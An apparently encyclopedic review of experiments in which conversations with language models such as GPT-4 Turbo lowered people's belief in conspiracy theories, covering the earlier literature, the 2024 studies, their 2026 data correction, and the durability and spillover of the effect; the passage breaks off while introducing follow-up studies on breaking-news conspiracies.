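# Experimental evidence that dialogue with language models durably reduces conspiracy beliefs

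## What was believed about correcting conspiracy beliefs before 2024

A conspiracy belief is the belief that a secret, malevolent plot by powerful actors explains an event or situation, when the available evidence contradicts this. A standard example is the belief that the United States government staged the 1969 moon landing. Such beliefs are common. *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories* (Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka, 2017) reported that over a third of Americans believed global warming was a hoax.

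Before 2024, most psychologists who studied conspiracy beliefs doubted that facts could change a believer's mind. That year, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that a short conversation with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo lowered people's confidence in such a belief by about a fifth. Whether facts work affects how an AI model should reply when a user states a conspiracy belief. If they achieve nothing, arguing only irritates the user, and it seems wiser to acknowledge the person and leave the belief alone, but the user misses something useful if facts do help and the model leaves them out.

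A model specification is a published document in which a developer states how its models should behave. OpenAI's, called the Model Spec, includes guidance on users with false or delusional beliefs.

Conspiracy beliefs differ from delusions, which are fixed false beliefs, often about oneself, that evidence does not change and that doctors regard as a possible symptom of illness. Thinking that NASA faked the moon landing is a conspiracy belief, while thinking that NASA has put a transmitter in your teeth may well be a delusion. Research on correcting conspiracy beliefs deals with the general public, so its results may not apply to people who are ill.

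Some conspiracies are real. The CIA ran secret mind-control experiments called MK Ultra, and tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking. Douglas and colleagues write that corporate and political elites have repeatedly conspired against the public, and that conspiracy theories have helped to expose them. Some definitions therefore allow a conspiracy theory to be true. *Investigating conspiracy theories in the light of narrative persuasion* (Adornetti, 2023) uses one from Douglas and Sutton, which requires only secret coordination towards an outcome that is of public interest and not yet public knowledge. A narrower definition that covers only false theories is more useful for research on correction, because that research aims to change false beliefs.

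### Reasons to expect failure

The most influential explanation started from the needs a conspiracy belief might meet. Douglas and colleagues sorted the motives for holding one into epistemic (wanting to understand and be certain), existential (wanting to feel safe and in control) and social (wanting to think well of oneself and one's group). They pointed to experiments in which conspiracy belief rose when people felt unable to control outcomes and fell when the experimenters affirmed their sense of control. Van Prooijen and Douglas (2018) stated more bluntly in *Belief in conspiracy theories* that negative emotions cause these beliefs and rational deliberation does not. If that is right, a fact sheet about the moon landing doesn't address the cause of the belief, because a person who adopted it out of powerlessness will feel just as powerless after reading the sheet.

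In the same 2017 review, Douglas and colleagues found little evidence that conspiracy beliefs meet the needs that draw people to them, which leaves a gap in this argument. In experiments, exposure to conspiracy theories lowered people's sense of control, and persuasive cases for conspiracies about vaccines and climate change made them more uncertain. The beliefs seemed "more appealing than satisfying". If a belief gives little comfort, it is hard to see how comfort could protect it from facts. Douglas and colleagues cautioned that the participants were mostly students and survey panellists who did not already believe in conspiracy theories, and that the comfort might be real for alienated or disadvantaged people. They also counted a desire for accuracy among the epistemic motives, and a good correction would serve that desire.

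A related idea is motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether one welcomes its conclusion. People who reason this way scrutinize unwelcome facts but accept welcome ones unchecked. A believer whose identity or friendships depend on the belief has a motive to do this. *The role of conspiracy mindset in reducing support for child vaccination*, an American study of attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines, found that conspiracy-minded people avoided particular news sources. This is some evidence of motivated reasoning, since a person who only wanted an explanation would have no reason to avoid them. But avoiding a news source is different from rejecting an argument one has read, so the finding may be better evidence of whether corrections reach believers than of how believers respond to them.

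Conspiracy beliefs are hard to correct partly because every conspiracy theory claims that the plotters hide their tracks. If investigators search the archives for a plot and find nothing, the believer can count the empty archive as proof of how thorough the plotters were. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* gives this as one reason why corrections have had mixed results, and O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, add that institutions which debunk a theory come to look like accomplices. Researchers call such theories self-sealing. This resistance to correction requires only the theory's own logic, not anxiety or wounded pride. The argument shows that a believer *can* absorb any contrary fact, but only experiments can show whether believers usually do.

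A last account is that conspiracy beliefs are commitments that bring social benefits, or signals of loyalty to a group, rather than attempts to get things right. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) cites work by Mercier and by Williams for this idea. If it is correct, contrary evidence gives believers little reason to change their minds. Research on group conflict is partly consistent with this account, since people on the losing side of a political contest appear more likely to believe conspiracy theories. Participants in an anonymous survey have no audience, so they might concede a point there and take it back among friends. A drop in belief five minutes after an argument would therefore not refute the signalling account, but a drop that lasted for months would be harder to reconcile with it.

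### How to read the experiments

An invented example shows how researchers test such claims. Two hundred people each name one conspiracy belief they hold, called the focal belief. Each then gives a belief rating, which is their confidence that the belief is true, from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The ratings average 80. A computer then randomly assigns people to two groups of 100. In the debunking group, each person talks with a language model that argues against their focal belief. In the control group, each person has a control conversation with the model about something unrelated, such as whether cats make better pets than dogs. Everyone then rates their focal belief again, and the average is now 64 in the debunking group and 78 in the control group.

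The debunking group's rating fell by 16 points, which is 20 per cent of its starting value. The control group's rating also fell, by 2 points, although nobody argued with that group. The best estimate of the argument's effect is therefore the difference, 14 points. Random assignment makes this comparison fair because, with enough people, it spreads stubborn and easily persuaded people about evenly across both groups.

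Belief ratings can fall even in the control group because experiments of this kind usually admit only people whose first rating is 50 or more. Someone who would answer 45 on some days and 60 on others gets in only if he is first asked on a 60 day, so his next rating is likely to be lower. This is called regression to the mean, and it tends to lower the second score of any group selected for high first scores. Without a control group, researchers would mistake this drop for an effect of the treatment.

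Researchers also report an effect size, usually Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the ratings are. If the standard deviation in the example is 20 points, the 14-point difference gives a *d* of 0.7. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. But *d* also depends on which ratings are used to calculate the standard deviation. Ratings taken at the start of the experiment all lie between 50 and 100, so their standard deviation is smaller, perhaps 14 points, and the same change gives a *d* of 1.0. Values of *d* from studies that choose the standard deviation differently are therefore not strictly comparable.

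*Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* cautions that people who agree with a conspiracy theory in a survey may not be heavily invested in it or ready to act on it.

### What earlier interventions achieved

O’Mahony and colleagues made the first broad review of attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs. They searched the literature in June 2021 and found 25 usable studies with 7,179 participants, which gave 48 comparisons between an intervention and some baseline. In 21 of these the intervention changed belief. That is often taken as a success rate of about 40 per cent, but it is a rough one, because the 48 include interventions that researchers had designed to *raise* conspiracy belief for the sake of contrast. Only a handful of effects were medium or large. The main results for attempts to lower belief were these:

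| Intervention | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Counterargument appealing to empathy | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Ridicule of believers | 0.11 to 0.20 |
| Rational counterargument | 0.13 to 0.27 |
| Debunking | 0.29 |
| Debunking, with the motives and fallacies behind conspiracy theories explained | 0.37 |
| Tasks that prompt analytical thinking | 0.34 to 0.49 |
| Tasks that prompt resistance to persuasion | 0.30 to 0.56 |
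| Inoculation by exposing faulty logic | 0.91 |
| Three-month university class on pseudoscience | 1.07 |
| Inoculation with facts | 1.31 |

The large numbers at the bottom are less useful than they look. Inoculation means giving people a weakened version of a conspiracy argument, together with its refutation, before they meet the real thing. It is meant to prevent a belief, but the people in question here already hold one. Much of the benefit also disappeared when researchers warned participants that somebody would try to inoculate them. The three-month class was tested in a single study, and few believers will enrol in a class that long. The results on analytical thinking all came from one article. One of its methods was to have people read a difficult font, and later researchers failed to reproduce a finding that the article relied on to check that method.

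Counterargument, the approach a chatbot or a worried relative would try, had small or very small effects. The appeal to empathy was the least effective. It described the harm that conspiracy beliefs do rather than expressing sympathy for the believer, so its result provides little evidence about how well gentle replies work.

Lukasz Stasielowicz found a similar result in a later and larger synthesis, *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, which combined 273 effect sizes from 56 samples and 27,996 people. The average was *g* = 0.16, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.12 to 0.20 (*g* is *d* with a small correction for sample size). Costello and colleagues already quoted this average in 2024 as the benchmark for past work. Stasielowicz judged 82 per cent of the studies to be at high risk of bias. One reason, Dolan (2026) explains in *Data from 28,000 people reveals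 which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, is that participants who read arguments against a conspiracy theory can guess what the researcher hopes to find.

Bago and Bonnefon (2024), in *Generative AI as a tool for truth*, a commentary that *Science* published alongside the GPT-4 experiments, reported that earlier interventions encouraging reflective, analytical thinking had lowered conspiracy beliefs by one to six points on a 100-point scale. That range does not include attempts to change beliefs with factual arguments.

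Researchers had little evidence on whether even these modest changes lasted. Most studies in the 2023 review measured belief once, immediately after the intervention, and only the study of the three-month class followed people for longer. Karen Douglas, who co-wrote the work on psychological needs, told Scientific American that researchers "need to know that the interventions will last over time". The review also deliberately excluded clinical populations, so it provides no direct evidence about people with delusions.

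### Were the corrections too generic?

The pessimistic accounts predict small effects, but poor corrections would also produce them, and Costello and colleagues proposed this as a rival explanation. Committed believers often know a great deal about their subject, much of it wrong or misread, and can overwhelm a sceptic who knows only the official version. They also believe for different reasons. Two people might think the moon landing was faked, one because the flag seems to flutter in the film and the other because he has read that radiation would have killed the crew. A leaflet about the flag may persuade the first person but won't change the second's mind. Its average effect would then be small, and a researcher might conclude that believers ignore evidence when half of them never received any that addressed their reasons.

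The earlier literature gives this explanation some support. The counterargument studies in the 2023 review measured a general leaning towards conspiracy theories, which O'Mahony and colleagues describe as more stable than belief in any particular theory, whereas the two strongest inoculation results came from measures of a specific belief. Stasielowicz likewise found larger effects when the arguments addressed the belief that the questionnaire measured, and estimated that interventions combining fact-checking, tailoring and better questionnaires could exceed *g* = 0.3. Few researchers had tried to persuade actual believers. Several of the experiments that Costello and colleagues list gave arguments against a specific theory to randomly selected online workers, who may have had little belief in it to reduce. The confident view that facts do not work on believers therefore rested on rather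 few direct tests.

Other evidence fits both explanations. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis of corrections to misinformation in general, covering 6,878 people, found that corrections worked less well when the audience had come up with its own reasons for the false claim. Motivated reasoning could explain this result, with people resisting the correction to protect their belief. But the result could also occur because generic corrections never addressed the reasons people had thought of.

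To separate them, someone would have to ask hundreds of believers for their reasons and answer those reasons with accurate, specific facts, whatever theory each person named. No human debunker knows enough to do that, but a language model might be able to. If believers still didn't change their minds, the lack of a proper answer could no longer explain why. Bago and Bonnefon argued that even if this approach worked, it might do less for false beliefs that people hold casually and have never thought to justify, because those people may have no reasons to answer.

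## The two GPT-4 experiments of 2024 and their correction in 2026

If generic corrections failed because they missed a believer's own reasons, a reply that answers those reasons should do better. Costello and colleagues tested this in two experiments in 2024, the first in January and the second in two waves in February and March. They recruited Americans from Connect, a commercial pool of paid survey-takers, and used quotas to match the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis after seeing the results.

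### The procedure

Participants first wrote briefly about why they take surveys. GPT-4 Turbo scored the answers for coherence, and people with poor scores could not continue. This kept out bots and anyone unwilling to write.

Each remaining person described a conspiracy theory they found credible, then the evidence that had led them to it. One participant wrote that the moon landings were filmed in a studio to raise Americans' spirits. The participant argued that the Van Allen belts, zones of radiation around the Earth, would have killed any astronauts on the way, and that no other country had managed a landing since, although China had the money and the motive. Others who doubted the landings cited the movement of the flag, the lack of stars in the sky or the supposed help of the film director Stanley Kubrick.

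GPT-4 Turbo next condensed each description into one sentence. The researchers had told it to state the basic claim in words the participant would accept, without the evidence or any mention of a conspiracy theory. For the moon-landing sceptic, the sentence might be "NASA faked the moon landings". The participant then rated their belief in the sentence for the first time. The researchers meant to analyse only people who had named a genuine conspiracy theory, received an accurate summary of it and rated it at 50 or more. In the first experiment, 72 per cent of those who completed the opening questions qualified.

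A computer assigned about 60 per cent of participants to the debunking group and the rest to the control group. The researchers told everyone that they would be talking to an AI. In the debunking group, the model's instruction began "Your goal is to very effectively persuade users to stop believing" and then named the theory. The researchers also instructed the model to use simple language and to base its arguments on the person's own reasoning. They gave it the person's starting rating and everything the person had written about their evidence, so it could address the radiation belts immediately with the moon-landing sceptic. It could not search the web.

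The conversations lasted three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. The model's replies often ran to hundreds of words, with headings and lists. The researchers put the transcripts online, and a Nieman Lab writer who read some of them was struck by how polite the model and most participants were. One participant, who had believed in the Illuminati, a secret society that supposedly steers world events, told the model that this was "the very first time I have gotten a response that made real, logical, sense".

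People in the control group talked to the same model for the same number of rounds about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. In the cats-and-dogs version, the researchers told the model to disagree with the person's preference. They found no significant differences between the three versions, so simply arguing with a machine does not seem to lower belief in conspiracy theories. After the conversation, everyone in both groups rated their original sentence again.

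The second experiment fixed some weaknesses of the first. In January, participants had rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before describing their own, and the list might have suggested theories to them. The researchers dropped the list. They also asked for a theory less bluntly, first explaining what such theories are and then asking whether the person found any compelling. They disabled pasting to stop participants from having a chatbot write their answers.

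### How far belief fell

The table gives the main results. The corrected sample sizes come from the September 2026 version of *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), the public archive of the experiments' data. The archive's summary repeats the main finding, a fall in belief of about 20 per cent, but gives no new averages for each experiment, so the remaining rows show the results as first reported.

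| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants after screening, corrected | 748 | 1,346 |
| Participants after screening, as first reported | 774 | 1,553 |
| Average starting rating, debunking group | 83.6 | 80.7 |
| Fall in the debunking group | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Fall in the control group | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Difference between the groups, in points (95% interval) | 16.8 (13.8 to 19.7) | 12.3 (10.1 to 14.7) |
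| Effect size (*d*) | 1.15 | 0.79 |

On the rating scale, 75 means "probably true". In the first experiment, the debunking group's average rating started above 75 and fell to about 66, between "uncertain" and "probably true".

The well-known figure of 20 per cent is the fall in belief ratings within the debunking group. The effect relative to the control group is 20 per cent of the starting rating in the first experiment and 15 per cent in the second. It isn't clear why the second effect was smaller, because the researchers changed several things at once.

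Both values of *d* are far above the average of 0.16 in Stasielowicz's synthesis of earlier interventions, but the comparison overstates the chatbot's advantage. Costello and colleagues calculated *d* from the narrow spread of the starting ratings, which was about 15 points in the first experiment. With a spread of 20 points, the same fall would have given a *d* of 0.84, which is still large by the usual convention and several times the effect of most earlier interventions.

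Describing a belief at length might change how people then rate it, so the researchers ran a check on the 303 people in the first experiment whose focal belief closely matched one of the 15 listed theories. These people had rated that theory before they were asked to explain it. Measured from the earlier rating, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 12.0 points more than the control conversation did (*d* = 0.70), a smaller effect than the 16.8 points in the main analysis.

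### Most believers still believed

Belief can fall by an average of 20 per cent while most people continue to believe. The average participant started well above 80. Someone who starts at 84 and falls by 20 per cent ends at 67, still above the midpoint of 50. To drop below the midpoint, that person would have to fall by more than 40 per cent, about twice the average fall.

In the first experiment, 27.4 per cent of the debunking group rated their focal belief below 50 after the conversation, compared with 2.4 per cent of the control group. MIT Sloan's press release, *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024), described about one in four participants as having disavowed the theory. That description is generous, because the group includes anyone whose rating fell from 55 to 45.

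The average also doesn't show how unevenly people changed. A fall of 18 points could mean that everybody dropped by 18, or that a quarter of people dropped by 60 and the rest by 4. The share who crossed the midpoint suggests something in between, where a minority changed their minds and a larger number became somewhat less sure. This is useful to developers deciding how a model should answer such users, because a good argument may help even though most users who hear it probably won't say they were wrong.

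### Strong and important beliefs

Under the pessimistic accounts, facts will not persuade the most committed believers, even if they sway people who are half convinced. Costello and colleagues looked at commitment in several ways.

The size of the effect had a U-shaped relationship with people's initial confidence, but this relationship explained very little of the variation in ratings. In a small additional sample with no control group, the ratings of 57 people who had started at 90 or above fell by 12 points on average.

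The theory's personal importance made more difference to the effect. Participants in the second experiment rated how important the theory was to their beliefs or their understanding of the world, on a scale from 0 to 8. Among those who chose 8, the conversation lowered belief by 5.8 points more than the control conversation did, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4. This is less than half the average effect in that experiment, and the interval barely excludes zero. The corresponding *d* is 0.53, a medium effect by convention despite the small difference in points.

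The researchers also used a machine-learning method called a causal forest, which groups people by their characteristics and estimates the effect in each group. For people who called their belief extremely important, the median effect was 9.7 points, with a range from 4.5 to 17.7. So argument does weaken the beliefs that matter most to people, but less than it weakens others, and how much less is uncertain.

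Among participants most inclined to believe conspiracy theories in general, those in the top tenth for belief in the 15 listed theories, the dialogue reduced belief by 9.1 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 15.4. For the top twentieth, a more extreme group, the causal forest gave a median reduction of 15.4 points. These estimates differ too much for such similar groups to rely on either number, but both indicate a real fall in belief.

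The subject of the theory mattered little. The conversation significantly lowered belief in 11 of the 12 kinds of theory that were common enough to analyse separately, including two that divide Americans politically. Relative to the control group, belief that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election fell by 10.6 points, and belief in theories about COVID-19 fell by 11.8 points. These results suggest that loyalty to a political side does not make people immune to evidence.

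### Were the model's arguments true?

GPT-4 Turbo could have persuaded people with invented facts, so Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker to assess 128 of its claims. The fact-checker rated 127 (99.2 per cent) true, one misleading and none false, and found no liberal or conservative bias in any. Kurt Gray, a psychologist commenting on the research in Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024), took this as a sign that "GPT can stand up for truth".

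The 128 claims were all those in example conversations that the researchers chose to represent each of the 11 main subjects. This was a sensible way to cover the range of theories, but it did not produce a random sample of what the model told more than a thousand people. Even a random sample of 128 with no false claims would be compatible with a false-claim rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. At that rate, if a typical conversation contains a dozen claims, about one conversation in four would include a false one. Checking claims one at a time also cannot show whether an argument made up of true statements is one-sided.

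The model was instructed to argue participants out of whatever theory they named, so it might also reduce belief in theories that are true. About 1.2 per cent of participants in the second experiment named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra. Their belief rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group, but this estimate comes from fewer than 20 people, and the interval runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. The result is too imprecise to show whether the model can talk people out of true beliefs.

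GPT-4 Turbo had sorted the theories by plausibility. Belief in the least plausible theories, about 30 per cent of the total, fell by 16.3 points relative to the control group. Belief in the second most plausible category, a mixture of true statements and harmless theories, fell by 5.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The model seems to have been more persuasive when the facts supported its argument, as one would hope if people were persuaded by evidence.

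### The correction

The paper won a major prize from the publisher of *Science* in February 2026. A few months later, its authors told the journal that something was wrong with the data. In June, *Science* published an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of a problem while the journal investigates it.

In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Meagan Phelan, the communications director of *Science*, gave two reasons why people had difficulty reproducing some of the article's numbers. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, so the published analysis did not select participants exactly as the article described. An error in merging code had also added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers gave the journal a corrected analysis that started from the raw data, and reported that its results matched the original ones in direction,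 statistical significance and "substantive size".

Thomas Costello, the lead author, told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he was grateful for the chance to correct the record. He also said that none of the findings or conclusions would change, though at that point readers had only the researchers' assurance of this.

Some of the problems are visible in the accepted manuscript of the 2024 article. It lists 1,553 participants in the second experiment, but the numbers of men, women and others in the same sentence add up to 1,407. The shortfall is 9.4 per cent, the same as the share of participants the researchers said they had excluded from that experiment for reporting that the model had summarised their belief inaccurately. Only one of the counts seems to include these people. The 774 and 1,553 participants in the two experiments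 also do not add up to the 2,190 in the abstract.

On 29 September 2026, Costello and colleagues replaced the public data. The corrected files contain 748 screened participants from the first experiment and 1,346 from the second, or 2,094 altogether. Of these, 2,044 rated their focal belief before and after the conversation, and this number replaces 2,190 in the summary. The researchers still report an average fall in belief of about 20 per cent, which lasted two months and appeared even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

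A smaller discrepancy is that the 2024 manuscript described the main results as coming from a regression with robust standard errors, which allow the ratings to vary more in one group than in the other, while the original code used ordinary standard errors. The corrected analysis follows the code. The choice affects the width of the confidence intervals but not the estimated effects.

The new total is 146 participants lower than the old one. Even if all 146 had been in the debunking group, and their ratings had fallen by 50 points more than those of everyone else in it, removing them would lower that group's average fall by less than 6 points. The original effect across the two experiments was about 14 points, so more than half of it would remain. This rough calculation assumes that the rows the researchers kept were sound. But people excluded for failing the screening had failed it on answers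 they gave before the conversation, so sloppy screening gives no obvious advantage to either group.

As of early October 2026, *Science* does not appear to have published a formal correction. One may be close, since the researchers have deposited corrected figures, replacement supplementary materials and a detailed list of the changes in a second public archive. Until the journal finishes its evaluation, the safest reading is that the effect is real and about as large as reported, but that the second digit of any number in the 2024 article is unreliable.

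### Early objections

Participants might have lowered their ratings to please the researchers. The control conversation doesn't rule this out, because a chat about firefighters gives no hint of which answer the researchers want, while eight minutes of argument against a participant's theory makes it quite clear. The polite tone of the transcripts doesn't rule it out either, since a polite person may lower a rating by a few points for someone who has taken trouble over an answer.

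Two findings count against the objection that participants were only being agreeable. The effect was still there two months later, when people who had lowered their ratings only to be agreeable would have had less reason to keep them low. Participants also conceded more on implausible theories than on plausible ones, and people who were only being agreeable would have had no obvious reason to do so. The second finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may have argued less insistently against plausible theories and so given less of a hint about the expected answer.

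Behaviour would be better evidence than survey answers, and the researchers tried to measure it. In the last wave of the second experiment, they had GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory and asked the participant to sign. But the model often wrote the wrong petition. A person who thought the government was hiding aliens, for example, received one calling for more openness about aliens, which a believer would happily sign. The researchers had other people judge the petitions and abandoned the measure when only about half were found to oppose the theory. The worry about agreeable participants is therefore smaller than it was, but there is still no behavioural evidence to settle it.

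A second doubt is whether the participants were representative. People who answer surveys for money may be unusually willing to read long messages and consider them. The quotas did not cover politics, and nearly half of each sample were Democrats, while about a quarter were Republicans. The writing task screened out people who couldn't or wouldn't write coherently, and the second experiment excluded people using phones. The conversation had a larger effect on participants who already trusted AI and public institutions, though the causal forest still gave a median fall of 9.8 points for those with minimal trust in AI.

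Costello and colleagues tried to address part of this doubt with a sample from Lucid, a survey supplier whose respondents tend to be less attentive and rarely take academic surveys. Belief fell by 11 points from a starting average of 88, and the researchers concluded that the effect was not limited to attentive people. The sample does not support that conclusion, because everyone analyzed had passed attention checks. Of the 901 people who entered the survey, only 211 passed the checks and began the conversation, and the analysis covered the 101 of them who held a suitable belief. There was also no control group, so some of the 11-point drop may be regression to the mean.

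The researchers acknowledged that they had not tested people who attend conspiracy-related events or belong to groups built around a theory, and that few entrenched believers are likely to seek out a debunking chatbot. They also did not set out to study people with delusions.

The third objection comes from the theory that conspiracy beliefs meet psychological needs. A conversation about radiation belts doesn't meet those needs, so the person should still have them afterwards and could turn to another conspiracy theory. Kerem Oktar, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, raised a similar point in Nautilus about what he calls functional beliefs, which serve a purpose for the person who holds them, such as tying them to a community.

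Costello and colleagues argued that if psychological needs held conspiracy beliefs in place, evidence alone should not have weakened them, but it did. In the MIT Sloan press release, Costello said of the result that "much of the time, people just didn't have the right information". In their article, the researchers were more cautious and granted that needs and motives may still play some part.

The experiments did not measure participants' needs before or after the conversation, so they can't show whether a need went away. The weaker effect on important beliefs is what one would expect if those beliefs met a need, but also if people had simply gathered more reasons for them than three rounds of conversation could address. The results fit less well with the objection's prediction that people with an unmet need will turn to another theory. In the first experiment, belief in theories that the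 conversation had not covered fell slightly, when on this view it might have risen. Still, the objection is right that a lower belief rating is not the same as a solved problem. Someone who felt powerless before talking to GPT-4 Turbo may well have felt just as powerless afterwards, even if they were a little less sure of the conspiracy theory.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who had no part in the original research, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced its results in two independent experiments. This is reassuring because the merging error in the original data could not have affected data from new participants. However, the article includes no sample sizes or effects, and Nyhan does not seem to have published the experiments, so readers cannot check how closely they followed the original or how similar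 the results were.

A more recent experiment, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, followed the original procedure with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0 and included a control group. Conspiracy beliefs fell in this experiment too. This helps address a limitation that Costello and colleagues had acknowledged, that the effect might depend on GPT-4 Turbo.

People sometimes count a third work, Dollman's *Debunkbot Analysis* (2025), as a replication, partly because the word is in its subtitle. Dollman used data that Costello shared from debunkbot.com, a public website the original researchers set up so that anyone could try the conversation. More than 30,000 people had visited since September 2024, though most left without finishing. Among the visitors whose data Dollman analysed, 61 per cent were less certain of their theory after the conversation, 23 per cent had not changed and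 17 per cent were more certain.

These figures cannot show what the conversation caused, because the website had no control group. Many visitors also would not have counted as believers in the 2024 experiments. Dollman included people who started below 50, and 6 per cent of visitors rated their theory at 0 both before and after, so their belief had no room to fall. Others were plainly joking. GPT classified 44 per cent of those who wrote a description of any length as not having described a conspiracy theory, and two thirds of these continued anyway. The rating slider started at 50, so a visitor who clicked through without touching it would look like someone who was uncertain and stayed uncertain.

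The visitors were also an unusual group. They were 89 per cent white and 68 per cent Democratic or leaning that way, and more of them had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. About a third asked the researchers not to use their data, and Dollman regretted that these may be the very suspicious people researchers would most like to study. He rightly described his analysis as exploratory. It shows that ratings also fall among people who aren't paid to take surveys, but not how much of the fall the conversation caused.

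Dollman's account of using the site himself is in some ways more instructive than his percentages. When he argued that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory, he found the model friendly but evasive. It followed him from point to point and gave its best argument only when he asked for the most damaging piece of evidence against his view. In another conversation he suggested that ketogenic diets, which are very low in carbohydrates, have health benefits beyond cutting calories. This is at least plausible, and he had rated it at 55, only just on the side of belief. The model argued as though he were certain of something absurd, because it had been instructed to reduce his belief, even though a rating near 50 may have been about right.

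## How long the change lasted and which other beliefs it reached, 2024 to 2026

To check whether the change in belief lasted, Costello and colleagues contacted the participants in their first experiment again 10 days and two months after the conversation and asked them to rate the same sentence about their focal belief. They did not do this in the second experiment, so the word "durably" in their article's title depends on the first experiment alone.

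### The two follow-ups

After 10 days, 631 people answered the follow-up survey, and 529 did after two months. By then, 32.1 per cent of the debunking group and 31.1 per cent of the control group had dropped out. Dropout distorts a follow-up if the groups lose different kinds of people. For example, if participants who had gone back to believing were too annoyed to answer another survey, the debunking group's average belief would look lower than it really was. The nearly equal dropout rates make this less likely, as does the fact that people who dropped out of the debunking group had started with about the same belief ratings as those who stayed. But those ratings were taken before the conversation, so they can't show whether the people whom the model had persuaded were more likely to return.

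The researchers compared ratings over time with a regression that accounted for repeated ratings from the same person. Average belief at the end of the conversation differed by 0.6 points from the 10-day survey and by 0.03 points from the two-month survey. Neither difference was statistically significant. The interval for the two-month difference ran from −2.2 to 2.3, so belief may have risen again by about two points, but the data are not consistent with most of the 16.8-point effect disappearing.

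They also assumed, more pessimistically, that everyone who missed the follow-up had gone back to their starting rating. The effect was then 12.7 points, with an interval from 9.5 to 15.9. However, they put the missing share at 14 per cent of the sample, when about a third missed the two-month survey. With a third missing, the same assumption would reduce an effect of 16.8 points to roughly 11, still well above what Bago and Bonnefon reported for earlier interventions.

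All these figures come from the original analysis. Costello and colleagues corrected their data in September 2026 but kept the original rules for whom to include in the follow-up analysis. They still report that the effect remained after two months, but their summary of the corrected data does not include a new estimate of the size of that effect.

### What "durable" can mean

In this research, a change counts as durable if it still showed in the average rating at the last survey, two months after the dialogue. Nobody knows what the ratings were after six months or a year. The effect barely shrank in two months, so it is unlikely to vanish in the third, but believers keep encountering the theory online and among friends, and may find new arguments for it that the model never answered.

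The average can also stay stable while individual beliefs move in both directions. Some participants may have returned to their old view while others, who had conceded nothing at first, later became more doubtful. The average is probably what matters most to a developer deciding how a model should reply, but it is less helpful to a relative who wants to know whether one person's change of mind will last.

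Costello and colleagues took the persistence as a sign that people had thought the arguments through. They relied on a distinction in psychology between the central route to persuasion, in which people weigh the arguments, and the peripheral route, in which they respond to surface features such as the speaker's apparent status or an emotional appeal. Changes made through the central route tend to last longer. The two-month result fits that route, but the researchers inferred this from how long the change lasted and did not measure how carefully people had thought.

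None of the follow-ups was designed to study people with delusions, so two months of lower belief ratings among survey participants can't show whether a delusion would change, or for how long.

### Other conspiracy theories, and what people meant to do

Spillover is change in beliefs or intentions that the conversation did not address. Researchers could measure it in the first experiment because participants rated the 15 well-known theories again after talking to the model. The researchers left out any theory that matched the person's focal belief.

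Average belief in the remaining theories fell by 3.1 points in the debunking group, about 8 per cent, and rose by 1.6 points in the control group (*d* = 0.21). At two months the debunking group was still 2.5 points below its starting level. These changes look small partly because most people already disbelieved most of the list, so their ratings had little room to fall. When the researchers counted only the theories that a participant had first rated above 50, belief fell by 9.4 points in the debunking group and by 3.3 points in the control group. The control group's fall would be expected from regression to the mean, since those theories were selected for their high first ratings. The difference between the groups was therefore about 6 points, and at two months it was 5.3, with an interval from 2.3 to 8.4.

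So a conversation about the moon landing made people somewhat less sure of conspiracy theories about, say, the death of Princess Diana, although the model had presumably never mentioned her. One explanation is that participants learned to question all such theories more closely. Another is that many conspiracy theories support one another, so someone who stops believing that NASA faked the landing has one less example of a successful cover-up and may find other cover-ups a little less plausible. The ratings don't distinguish between these explanations.

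After the debunking conversation, participants in the second experiment reported stronger intentions to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their focal belief (standardised estimate 0.39) and to ignore or argue with people who held it (0.42). Their intention to join a protest in support of the theory did not fall significantly, but few had wanted to protest in the first place, so there was little room for a decrease.

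In the corrected 2026 analysis, the protest result comes from only the second of the experiment's two survey waves. In the first wave, the researchers asked about protests "related to" the theory without saying which side the protesters were on, so both firm believers and firm opponents could have given high answers. They reworded the question for the second wave. The evidence on intentions is much weaker than the evidence on belief because the researchers asked about all these intentions only once, minutes after the conversation, and never checked whether anyone had unfollowed an account.

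### Beliefs that looked harder to change

Many of the theories that participants chose in 2024 were old, and sceptics had spent years collecting evidence against them. Three later projects tested beliefs that seemed likely to be hard to change for reasons such as a lack of known facts, a link to prejudice or loyalty to a party. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who wrote the 2024 article, also co-authored all three, so none is an independent check on their earlier work.

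A method that relies on facts is harder to use against conspiracy theories about breaking news, because few facts are available in the first days. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments after two American shootings. The first began three days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024. The researchers cite a survey which found that, within a week, half of Americans had heard the claim that the shooting was staged and 11 per cent believed it. The second experiment began six days after the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

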